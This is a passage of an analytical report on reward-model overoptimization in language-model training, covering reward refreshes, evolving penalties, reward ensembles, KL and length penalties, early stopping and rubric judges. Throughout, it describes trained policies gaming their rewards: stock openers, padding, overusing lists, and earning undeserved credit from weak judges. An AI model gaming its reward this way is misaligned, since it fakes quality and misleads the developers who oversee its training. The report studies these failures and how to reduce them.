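- Instruction-following and agent prompts were unsuitable, because the reward model couldn't reliably tell whether an answer met complex constraints.

These findings concern the range of prompts on which the reward model was usable. None of them shows quality rising and then falling as optimization continues. The team responded by restricting the stage to the filtered HH-RLHF prompts, so the reward model's errors limited which tasks the stage could train on.

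The final run also penalized long answers. The penalty grew linearly with excess length and applied only when the reward model's raw score was positive. That cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, because a score of zero has no fixed meaning in a Bradley–Terry model.

The team released the checkpoint from iteration 29 without explaining the choice or discussing the iterations on either side. The choice is weak evidence that the policy had begun to game the reward, because teams routinely pick the best checkpoint under any reward. In the coding stage, where the reward was a set of tests, this team picked step 33 because the benchmark score peaked there.

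The plotted curves don't settle whether the reward was gamed either, because the same Skywork model produced both the training reward and the scores on unfamiliar prompts from Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult open-ended requests. The independent evidence comes from Claude Sonnet 4, which compared the model's answers before and after training with those of an early GPT-4. The model's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on three benchmarks of other skills changed by at most 1.3 points.

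The stage made the model better according to this judge, but no published results show whether iteration 15 or iteration 60 would have been better still. The gain also needs some discounting, because Lambert warns that preference tuning reliably raises scores on chat benchmarks graded by language models without a proportional improvement in real use. Creative writing remained the only benchmark on which Rufus-Air trailed the official post-trained release of the same base model, which scored 60.3%. A weak reward could explain that, as could a short stage that started from a low score. The team hasn't tried a reward model tuned for style.

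### Why step counts don't compare

Chang and colleagues publish enough settings to show that a step count means little, even within one project. In each step of every stage, the policy generates a batch of answers, and the training algorithm then updates the weights on that batch one or more times. The totals below follow from their settings.

| Stage | Steps | Answers per step | Weight updates per step | Total answers | Total updates |
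|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 29 | 3,840 | 2 | about 111,000 | 58 |
| Instruction following | 90 | 4,096 | 1 | about 369,000 | 90 |
| Coding | 33 | 8,192, later 4,096 | 8 | about 229,000 | 264 |

The RLHF and coding stages had about the same number of steps, but the coding stage made more than four times as many updates. The instruction-following stage had the most steps and the most answers, but made only a third as many updates as the coding stage. Its learning rate, which sets roughly how far each update moves the weights, was 1.5 times that of the other two stages. Karpathy never said whether his steps were batches or updates, so "10 steps or 20 steps" could mean several times more training under one reading than the other.

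Batch size also matters because averaging over more answers gives a less noisy estimate of which changes raise the reward. A larger share of each update then goes towards raising the reward, including by exploiting the reward model's errors. A run with small batches may therefore take many steps and still exploit the reward model less than a shorter run with large batches.

KL distance is a better unit because it doesn't depend on these settings, but none of these practitioners reports it for the runs they describe. Even KL distance isn't comparable between methods. Lambert points out that in Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used about ten times as much KL distance as best-of-n sampling to produce a curve of the same shape.

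The damage at a given distance also varies, because reward models differ in quality. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula with α = 1, gold reward at d = 30 is falling if β is 0.25 but still rising if β is 0.2. Two developers with these reward models could take exactly the same steps and honestly give opposite answers about whether RLHF can run that long.

Outsiders could measure some of what practitioners report by extending the Rufus-Air run. The base model, reward model and prompts are public, and the RLHF stage used nine machines with eight GPUs each. A team would first have to repeat the earlier stages or start from another post-trained model. It could then train well past iteration 29, record the KL distance at every checkpoint, and have people, or judges unrelated to Skywork, compare the answers. The result would apply to a fixed 8-billion-parameter reward model, which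 is probably a weaker reward than a leading laboratory would use.

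## Updating the reward model while training continues

The Rufus-Air team trained against a reward model that never changed, and released the policy from iteration 29. A developer who wants to train for longer can refresh the reward by retraining or amending it, during or between runs, using the current policy's answers. Corbitt does this on a small scale by reading outputs and rewriting the judge's instructions. In published experiments, a refresh usually helps, sometimes a lot, but none of them appears to show that it eliminates overoptimization.

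### How a refresh works

The developer first samples answers from the current policy. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, so it helps to sample from several recent versions too. People or a stronger model then compare the answers, which reveals the ones the reward model overrates. The developer either adds these comparisons to the old ones and retrains the reward model, or keeps it unchanged and subtracts a penalty for the fault from its score. Training then resumes with the corrected reward, from either the current policy or the original starting point.

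Suppose a reward model overrates answers that open by praising the question. Hardly any answers in its training data do this, so the error does little harm at first. Later, half of the policy's answers open with praise, and in many of the new comparisons, labelers choose the plainer answer. Retraining on these comparisons lowers the reward for opening with praise. More comparisons from the original policy would have done little, because few of its answers opened that way. *CoRe* (2026), a study of video generators, likewise argues that the core problem is that a fixed reward model gets no supervision on the new kinds of output that optimization creates.

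Each refresh requires new labels, and retraining takes more compute each time if the developer keeps all the old comparisons. Policy training must either pause while labelers work or continue, in which case the new labels describe the outputs of an outdated policy. Refreshing also changes the reward itself. Because reward model scores have no fixed zero, the developer can't measure progress by comparing rewards from before and after a refresh, and needs some independent measure of quality.

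### Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic updated its reward models about once a week. The models had become less reliable at high scores, which the researchers attributed to a shortage of comparisons between very good answers. In each round, they had crowdworkers compare answers from their best policies, mixed the new comparisons with the existing data, and trained new reward models and policies.

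Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models, but those models also had about 20% more data and better training settings. The researchers therefore trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings. One used a reward model trained on about 44,000 early comparisons. The other used a reward model trained on the same number, split equally among early data, answers selected by an earlier reward model, and answers from the refreshed policies. Crowdworkers preferred the second policy. This is good evidence that fresh data is more useful than old data, because people judged the policies and the amount of data was the same.

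The refreshed reward models still mispredicted how much crowdworkers would like the policies. The comparisons also became harder to predict. The final reward model picked the preferred answer in 74% of the early comparisons, 70% of comparisons between selected answers, and 67% of comparisons from the refreshed policies.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't help if labelers are asked the wrong question. For harmful requests, Anthropic had asked crowdworkers to pick the *more* harmful of two replies, so the data showed what to avoid but not what an excellent reply looks like. Earlier in the project, many policies recommended therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure, which Bai and colleagues attribute to over-optimizing for harmlessness. They eased the problem by adding more ordinary requests to training, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply in future.

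*Llama 2* (2023) describes a larger effort for Meta's open chat models. Annotators produced more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, and Meta trained five successive versions of the policy, gathering new comparisons on the latest version before each round. In the later rounds, Meta added PPO for 200 to 400 iterations. At about 330 seconds per iteration for the largest model, this would take 18 to 37 hours, so collecting the labels probably took longer than the reinforcement learning.

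Refreshing also made the model worse at writing rhyming poems when Meta trained the third version only on answers sampled from the second. Adding the best answers from all earlier rounds fixed this.

To check for overoptimization, Meta scored its policies with a second, more general reward model trained on public preference data. Meta had not yet seen any sign of overoptimization and suggested that the repeated updates might be the reason. It reported no comparison run without updates, so this explanation is untested. The check was also weak because Meta had used public preference data in training its main reward models, so the second model could share their errors.

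### Penalties written during training

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026), by researchers at the health technology company Sword Health. Their method leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts penalties from the model's scores. Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 of the policy's recent answers, each marked as scoring above or below the average for its prompt. It looks for faults in the high-scoring answers and may write one new penalty for a fault that appears under at least two prompts. A smaller model then checks every training answer against the current list, and the reward drops by 0.5 for each penalty the answer triggers. A penalty leaves the list once no sampled answer triggers it.

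The researchers trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, for 200 steps on two tasks. In clinical counselling, the policy wrote a counsellor's next reply, and a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences scored it. In creative writing, the policy wrote short stories, and a public reward model trained on human preferences scored them. Each step used 512 answers, so a run used about 102,000, slightly fewer than Rufus-Air used in its 29-step RLHF stage.

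External benchmarks substituted for gold reward. MindEval has a model counsel simulated patients and rates the conversations from 1 to 6. EQ-Bench Creative Writing rates stories from 0 to 100.

| | Reward model alone | With evolving penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling, step 200 | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Counselling, reward model's score late in training | 1.00 | 0.92 |
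| Writing, best checkpoint | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Writing, step 200 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Writing, reward model's score late in training | 12.19 | 10.93 |

When training used the reward model alone, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark score peaked early and then fell. The penalties reduced that fall from 0.32 to 0.12 points in counselling and from 4.1 to 1.6 in writing. They also raised the peak, so stopping the unpenalized run at its best checkpoint would not have closed the gap. The penalized runs still ended below their best checkpoints, though some of that drop may be noise, since the best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck.

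Without penalties, the policy settled into crude habits. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic". Habits also appeared in the model's written reasoning, which the reward model didn't score directly. The creative writing prompts came from a Reddit forum, and the share of reasoning passages that named it rose from 1% to 59%. With penalties, the common habits became rarer but persisted at low rates, and the list of habits tended to grow.

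About half of the late gain in counselling came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid stock phrases. Many of the penalties also target unnatural replies and stock phrases. Scores on the other four criteria, including clinical accuracy, rose by 0.19 to 0.35 points. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, which could have favoured the method. Two other judge models rated the same counselling conversations and found gains at least as large, but the researchers report no such check for the stories. The counselling comparison used one training run per method, and every judge was a language model.

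### Retraining on the exploits

Baldo and colleagues also tested two changes that might have made the penalties unnecessary. In the first, the policy held a conversation of up to four replies with a simulated patient, so that the reward model could detect repetition and score it lower. The benchmark score still rose and then fell.

In the second, they retrained the reward model on the exploits they had found. They paired high-scoring replies that triggered no penalty with replies to the same prompts that triggered at least one, which added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000. When they trained a new policy against the retrained reward model, the policy's reward score again kept climbing while its MindEval score rose and then fell. The retrained model's accuracy on test comparisons was 78.61%, against 78.48% before, so the usual accuracy check did not indicate how well either model would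 work in training.

The published list of faults from this run overlaps with the first list more than the researchers suggest when they describe the two sets as mostly different. Both lists include stacking several questions in one reply, restating the patient's words before asking anything, and offering a menu of options. Some faults are new, including curt sign-offs such as "Night." The curt sign-offs may be an overcorrection, since many of the original penalties targeted padding.

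The experiment is a harsh test of refreshing the reward model. The preferred replies had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, so any error the penalties had missed carried over into the new data. The reward model also stayed fixed throughout the new run. The result shows that one automated round wasn't enough, but not that repeated rounds with expert labels would fail.

### Repeating the refresh

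Wolf and colleagues tested repeated rounds of reward model updates on a policy with only 410 million parameters, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model to supply the gold labels. After one round, gold reward fell below zero once the KL distance passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at large distances. The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained under every design they tried.

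In these experiments, restarting each round from the original supervised model worked best. When training instead continued from the latest policy, the policy over-optimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Gao and colleagues' formula for repeated rounds adds up the distances as if each round continued from the last, which was the worst choice here. Restarting requires a new reinforcement learning run every time the reward model is refreshed. Anthropic did this in 2022, when it retrained its policy in each round.

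Smaller, more frequent updates could avoid both problems. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind report, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter policy together after every 64 comparisons. Their best version also requested labels for the pairs of answers where the reward model's estimated uncertainty was greatest. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched a policy trained on 200,000 comparisons collected in advance. Their projection of a 1,000-fold saving at a million comparisons extrapolates far beyond the data.

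Earlier algorithms that kept updating the reward model during training improved for a while and then collapsed. The DeepMind team prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to each training signal for the policy. Because this changed the policy's update but not the reward model's, the collapse may have come from instability in the algorithm rather than overoptimization. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro both supplied the labels and judged the results, so the finding that fewer labels were needed is better supported than any conclusion about real people's preferences.

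Other researchers try to update the reward model without new labels. In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) have the reward model predict its average score for a prompt, then train it to separate the policy's answers that score above that average from those below. Average accuracy on six reward model benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and a policy trained with the improved model won 54.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, up from 51.7%. But because the reward model's own scores determine its training labels, an answer it overrates becomes a positive example, and the error may grow. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a reward and a policy that adapt to each other without outside evidence can end up relying on the same shortcuts.

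Some tasks supply that evidence. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) retrains its reward model only on the policy's answers that pass a check for consistent outcomes. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) updates rubrics during training.

### Whether a limit that keeps coming back still binds

In these experiments, updating the reward model mostly made the peak higher, moved it further out, and made the decline after it gentler. In counselling, the update replaced some exploits with new ones and left others in place.

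The counselling runs also come close to the two strongest tests of a binding constraint, which are training longer on the same reward and improving the reward with training held fixed. More steps against the reward model alone lowered the benchmark score. Adding penalties at the same 200 steps raised it by 0.43, so the reward limited the unpenalized run. With penalties, the best checkpoint still came before the last one, so the final steps brought no measurable improvement, even though the score of 3.9 was well below the benchmark's maximum of 6.

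A reward model that needs constant correction still limits training if the corrections are expensive enough. The weekly rounds of 2022 and 2023 contained overoptimization but required new labels every week and, at Anthropic, a new policy each time. Evolving penalties are far cheaper because they need no new human labels and no restart, only a judge's check of every answer and an occasional reading by a larger model. If they worked as well on frontier models, a laboratory could keep pushing the limit back at little expense, and something else would probably limit training first.

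But the penalties catch a fault only after the policy has begun to produce it, and only if a language model can notice it by reading several answers. That model will probably miss plausible invented details. Correcting those requires labelers to look up the claims, which probably costs far more than using an automatic judge.

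## Reward ensembles, penalties and early stopping

Refreshing a reward corrects a fault only after the policy has begun to exploit it. Developers can also guard against faults they haven't found yet, without collecting new labels, by scoring each answer with several reward models and lowering the score when the models disagree, or by limiting how far training goes. Both approaches reduce overoptimization in published experiments, but limiting training also gives up some of the improvement that a better reward would allow.

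### How several reward models give one reward

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same answer. A fixed rule combines their scores into one reward, which can be their mean, median or minimum, or their mean minus a penalty proportional to their variance.

Suppose three reward models score a decent answer at 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8. Another answer to the same prompt exploits errors in two of the models, which score it at 3.0 and 2.8, while the third scores it at −1.0. The table shows what each rule returns with a variance penalty weight of 0.5. The last column adds an answer that exploits errors in all three models.

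| Rule | Ordinary answer (1.0, 1.2, 0.8) | Exploit that fools two models (3.0, 2.8, −1.0) | Exploit that fools all three (3.0, 2.8, 2.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.60 | 2.80 |
| Median | 1.00 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | −1.00 | 2.60 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0.99 | −0.09 | 2.79 |

If the exploit fools two of the three models, the mean and the median still rank it above the ordinary answer, so training would reinforce it. The minimum ranks it below the ordinary answer, and so does the variance penalty if its weight is large enough. With a weight of 0.1, the exploit would score 1.26 and still rank above the ordinary answer. If the exploit fools all three models, every rule rewards it because the models don't disagree.

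The cautious rules also discourage some good answers. If one model wrongly gives an unusually good answer a low score, that answer could get the same scores of 3.0, 2.8 and −1.0 and the same low reward.

Taking the minimum score across an ensemble can also fail because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so one model might score every answer to a prompt 5 points higher than the others do. If the third model did this, the minimum would be 1.0 for the ordinary answer and 2.8 for the exploit, so the exploit would rank higher. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. The mean doesn't have this problem, because a constant offset raises every answer's mean score equally.

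### Two experiments with different conclusions

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' synthetic experiment with open models. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labeled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They then trained five proxy reward models on identical data, varying only the random seed, which changed the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final scoring layer.

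In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models ended with up to about 30% higher gold reward than the average single model. With noisy labels, the gain was up to about 75%. Scoring answers by the ensemble's minimum reward or with a variance penalty led to no overoptimization, but scoring them by the mean did when the labels were noisy. These gains were measured at the end of each run, when a single model's gold reward may already have fallen from its peak, so the gain over a single-model run stopped at its peak would presumably be smaller.

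Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Over 3,000 PPO steps, using the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing variance among its scores reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, and the final gold reward was significantly lower.

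Eisenstein and colleagues at Google used human labels instead of a gold model, covering both preferences between answers and factual consistency. They suspected that reward models built on the same pretrained network would make the same mistakes. To test this, they pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

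The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons. For summaries, the largest averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when Eisenstein and colleagues had them pick the best of 16 answers, two models with different pretraining chose different answers more than half the time.

This disagreement made ensembles useful. In best-of-n sampling on the summary task, summaries chosen by single reward models of the largest size beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. Ensembles of five models with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and ensembles with separate pretraining raised it to 90%. Under reinforcement learning, the evaluation model's scores still fell in some runs while the training reward rose, most often with single models and least often with separately pretrained ensembles.

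The experiments also produced conflicting results about which rule is best. Coste and colleagues favoured the cautious rules. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives and that the plain mean was usually the best or close to it. The cautious rules did slightly better only for their smaller models on the summary task, which suggests that caution helps when the models are noisy. Most of Coste and colleagues' models were even smaller, and their labels were often noisier.

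### Errors that every member shares

Each reward model in an ensemble scores an answer with an error that is partly shared by all the models and partly its own. If the individual parts are independent, averaging five models cuts their variance to a fifth but leaves the shared part unchanged. Subtracting a variance penalty doesn't remove the shared part, because an error that raises every score equally doesn't change the variance. Taking the minimum score doesn't remove it either, because every score includes it.

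The reward models in an ensemble share errors largely because they share training data. If labelers preferred slightly longer summaries, every model can learn the same bias towards length and extrapolate it in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where optimization tends to take the policy.

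The ensembles failed to prevent five changes in the models' outputs. Training for summary quality doubled the length of both the summaries and the longest passage copied from the source. Training for factual consistency produced shorter summaries that left out numbers. After reinforcement learning, about half of a helpful assistant's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in its preference data.

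The list result doesn't clearly support Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation that all members agreed. Training against the ensemble's mean produced a policy that wrote lists about 50% of the time, and so did training against three of the five members individually. This resembles the example in which an exploit fools two models out of three. A stricter rule for combining scores might have helped with lists, but the comparison covers only the mean.

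Giving each model a different slice of the preference data would make the models more diverse, but Coste and colleagues trained every model on all the data because models trained on less of it performed worse. Slices from the same pool of labelers would also carry the same biases. Coste and colleagues treated the gold model's preferences as the truth, so they couldn't observe any bias that real labelers would have passed on to all five proxies. This may be why their results look more favourable.

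### Averaging weights, and ensembles in released models

Running five reward models on every training answer takes a lot of compute and storage. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) puts the storage for ten separate reward models, each built on a 2-billion-parameter model, at about 90 gigabytes, compared with 9.34 gigabytes for a single network with ten scoring layers. But models that share a network can differ less. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear scoring layers.

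Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained network, with slightly different settings, and averaged their weights into a single model that takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals. On a summarization task, the policy trained on the averaged model beat one trained on a single reward model 79.4% of the time, according to an automated preference measure. A separate control reward still rose and then fell, but averaging more models raised the peak and delayed the fall.

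Weight averaging, the kind of ensemble that takes the least compute, works only if the models share their pretraining, because averages of networks trained separately from scratch perform badly. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles helped most when their members were pretrained separately, so weight averaging can't use the most effective source of diversity they found.

Google DeepMind used weight-averaged reward models to train Gemma 3, part of its family of lightweight open models. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that combined these reward models, trained on human feedback, with feedback from running code and known answers to mathematics problems. The report attributes broad gains to the whole post-training recipe but doesn't isolate the contribution of weight averaging. It also doesn't show that Google DeepMind used the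 technique for its strongest models.

Google's translation models use a more varied ensemble. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) lists five reward signals:

- a learned metric that scores a whole translation
- a model that marks errors in particular passages
- a simple measure of textual overlap with a reference translation
- a language-model judge that marks unnatural phrasing
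- a general reward model from Gemma 3's post-training

These signals differ in type as well as random seed, so they probably share fewer errors than five models trained on the same comparisons. The team summed the signals, which works like a weighted mean and does not penalize disagreement.

Professional translators compared the 27-billion-parameter model with the Gemma 3 model it was built from on ten language pairs. The fine-tuned model was better on seven, about equal on the two with German as the target language, and worse on Japanese to English because it mistranslated more names. The comparison doesn't isolate the ensemble's effect, because the team also gave the model supervised fine-tuning and reported no run with a single reward.

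No public document appears to describe a leading laboratory using an ensemble of reward models to train its flagship model. This is weak evidence about whether any of them does, because the laboratories publish little about their rewards.

### Limits on the optimization itself

The KL penalty needs only the starting policy and a weight. With the penalty, optimal training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by e^(g/w), where g is the gap between their rewards and w is the weight. Suppose a policy gives the odder of two possible answers to a prompt 0.1% of the time, but the reward model scores it 5 points higher. After optimal training, the odder answer's share is about 1.2% if w is 2, 13% if w is 1, and 96% if w is 0.5.

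A heavy penalty protects the run from unusual answers that are nonsense, but it also prevents the policy from learning unusual answers that are much better than the usual ones, because it depends only on how far the policy has moved. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the penalty doesn't correct the reward model's errors, and that developers want the policy to move when the reward is reliable. Ramé and colleagues warn that the penalty can cause underfitting, meaning that the policy learns too little.

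Length penalties target one known fault, which is that answers grow too long. The developer chooses an acceptable length and how quickly the reward falls beyond it, as the Rufus-Air team did. This stops answers from growing without limit, but it also lowers the reward for answers that need to be long. The developer also has to know whether training is making answers too long or too short. A penalty on long summaries could have helped the summary-quality runs in *Helping or Herding?* but would not have helped the factuality runs, where the summaries were already too short.

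The ODIN method removes much of the incentive to pad answers without requiring developers to choose an acceptable length. Its reward model has two outputs, and training pushes whatever correlates with length into one of them. The developer discards that output and trains the policy on the other. This can also remove credit for longer answers that people prefer because they explain more. Other habits, such as overusing lists, need their own corrections.

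When a reward is the sum of several components, a policy can score well by pushing the easiest one far beyond the point where it helps. Anthropic's early policies did something like this when they recommended therapy to anyone who sounded upset. Constrained RLHF limits each component, so that exceeding the limit earns no more reward. To set the limits, the developer needs an independent measure of quality to find where each component stops tracking it. A limit set too low also prevents real improvement.

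Giving each reward component diminishing returns is a softer alternative to a fixed limit. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) does this by applying a curve borrowed from economics to each component before combining them. The researchers compared this method with adding the components directly, using a 2-billion-parameter policy and separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used the method alongside a KL penalty, so their results don't show that it can replace one.

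### Early stopping as evidence

Early stopping keeps the checkpoint where quality peaked, so it needs a measure of quality other than the training reward. It prevents the release of a degraded model if that measure doesn't share the reward's errors.

Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensemble, and with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those preferences. PaLM 2 revealed more reward hacking, so a developer who relied on the larger reward model might have stopped training too late. Eisenstein and colleagues raise a similar concern about Anthropic's 2022 check, which trained one reward model on each half of the preference data. Both reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data, so the check may have understated reward hacking.

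A developer with a good outside measure of quality can stop training before overoptimization reaches users. But the reward can still be what limits the model, because a better reward could raise its peak quality. In Baldo and colleagues' counselling experiment, for example, the best checkpoints with and without evolving penalties differed by 0.23 points, a gap that early stopping could not have closed.

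A heavy KL penalty can hide the limit even better. In Coste and colleagues' runs with a single reward model, a penalty weight of 0.2 removed the decline in gold reward. That curve alone would suggest that overoptimization wasn't a problem, but the ensemble with a much lighter penalty reached a higher final gold reward. A laboratory that reports no overoptimization may be training very cautiously.

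Early stopping doesn't prove that the reward limited the run, however. A run may also end because the budget is spent, the learning algorithm is unstable, or the policy already does the task about as well as the evaluation can measure. Early stopping suggests that the reward was the limit only if independent quality measures had stopped improving and a better reward would have raised them further. Even then, the reward may limit only one skill, such as chat, while compute limits the model as a whole.

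## Language-model judges with rubrics

Early stopping and KL penalties limit how far a policy can be optimized against a flawed reward, while rubrics are an attempt to make the reward less flawed. A rubric judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion, so a developer can see what earned a high score, which a reward model's single score doesn't show. But policies learn to game rubric rewards too. The judge can credit an answer for a criterion it doesn't meet, or an answer can meet every criterion and still be bad. In published experiments, a more accurate judge removes most of the undeserved credit, but it can't penalize faults that the rubric doesn't mention.

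### From criteria to one reward

Experts can write a rubric for each training prompt, but this is expensive, so developers often have a language model do it. Each criterion carries a weight, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge reads the prompt, the answer and the criteria, and returns yes or no for each criterion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Scale AI, a company that sells training data, combine the verdicts as follows:

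R = (weights of desirable criteria met + absolute weights of undesirable criteria avoided) / (absolute weights of all criteria)

The reward lies between 0 and 1. If all the weights are equal and positive, it is the fraction of criteria the answer meets.

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe. A rubric might give a weight of 5 to saying that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, 2 to advising the patient to ask a doctor or pharmacist, and −3 to recommending a dose of ibuprofen.

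| Answer | Bleeding risk (5) | Ask a professional (2) | Recommends a dose (−3) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the bleeding risk | Yes | No | No | 0.8 |
| Explains the bleeding risk, says to ask a pharmacist, and recommends a dose | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.7 |
| Says to be careful when mixing medicines and to ask a pharmacist | No | Yes | No | 0.5 |
| Explains the bleeding risk, says to ask a pharmacist, and suggests aspirin instead | Yes | Yes | No | 1.0 |

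The answer that suggests aspirin earns the full reward because no criterion mentions aspirin, even though it also raises the risk of bleeding. The vague answer about mixing medicines should earn 0.5, but a careless judge might count it as a warning about bleeding and give it 1.0.

Most experiments with rubrics use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to train the policy. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt (16 in the Scale AI study), and the algorithm reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. If every answer gets the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Yes/no verdicts make ties common because they allow few different rewards. Three equally weighted criteria, for example, allow only four.

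Instead of a yes/no verdict, a judge can return a continuous score, such as the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities of answering yes and no. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried both in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, with Mistral-7B, a small open model, as the judge. On a dataset with known labels, continuous scores put a whole group of answers in the right order 75.3% of the time, compared with 31.4% for yes/no verdicts.

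With continuous scores, however, equal weights no longer give criteria equal influence. If the judge scores answers that meet a clear criterion 20 points higher than answers that don't, but only 2 points higher for a vague criterion, the clear criterion counts ten times as much. Fan and colleagues call this score difference the criterion's reward gain. When they used the true labels to give every criterion the same gain, the share of correct orderings fell to 70.3%, partly because rescaling a vague criterion also magnifies its noise.

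### Judges that write their own evaluation

A generative reward model doesn't need to be given a list of criteria. It reads the prompt and the answer, writes its own critique or criteria, and then assigns the score directly, whereas a rubric judge's score comes from a fixed formula. In the warfarin example, a generative model could lower the score for the aspirin even if nobody had thought of aspirin beforehand. But its standard can change from one answer to the next, and a developer can't correct it by editing a criterion.

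One well-known example is DeepSeek-GRM. In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) group it with models that write a critique or a rubric for every answer before scoring it, and object that this makes training very slow. Their objection doesn't address how easily a policy can game such a model. Having the model evaluate each answer several times and averaging the scores would even out random errors but, as with an ensemble of reward models, would leave any error that all the evaluations share.

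To post-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active per token, DeepSeek (2026) first trained a separate specialist model for each area, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. Each specialist was trained with supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO, guided by "reward models tailored to specific success criteria", which could mean scoring reward models, rubric judges, generative reward models or verifiers. A single model then learned from all the specialists through on-policy distillation, in which it writes answers and training moves its probabilities towards those the specialists would assign.

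Training specialists separately should contain some of the damage from a bad reward. If the instruction-following specialist learns to game its reward, the coding specialist won't pick up the habit from it. But the final model is trained to imitate all the specialists, so it can copy their bad habits, and imitation alone does nothing to discourage them.

DeepSeek summarizes results comparing its finished models with rivals on knowledge, reasoning, agent tasks and long documents. In reasoning, it puts its largest model about three to six months behind the best closed models. These scores show that the recipe works overall, but they would look much the same whether the developers stopped a training stage because a learned reward no longer tracked quality or because they had used up their compute.

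### A weak judge and a strong judge

To measure how the judge affects training, the Scale AI researchers changed only the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open-weight model that costs much more to run.

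To check both judges, a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics. Before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

The researchers define an exploitation rate to separate real improvement from undeserved credit. They compare the policy's answers at checkpoints 25 steps apart and find the criteria that the training judge credits only at the later one. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members reject. If the judge newly credits 200 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 80 of them, the rate is 40%.

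| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation rate in medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate in science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Best HealthBench score | 29.3 at step 200 | 31.9 at step 350 |
| HealthBench score at step 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and the untrained policy scored 21.4 on it. When trained with the weak judge, the policy later lost about a fifth of the gain it had made by step 200. The paper reports a 25% loss, but its table shows 19%. The weak judge's reward kept rising throughout, so it gave no signal to stop training.

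The HealthBench decline is stronger evidence of overoptimization than the exploitation rate, which can rise even when the policy learns no new exploits. A criterion can also be newly credited because of random variation in the policy's answers or the judge's grading. As real improvement slows, these chance credits make up a larger share of new credits.

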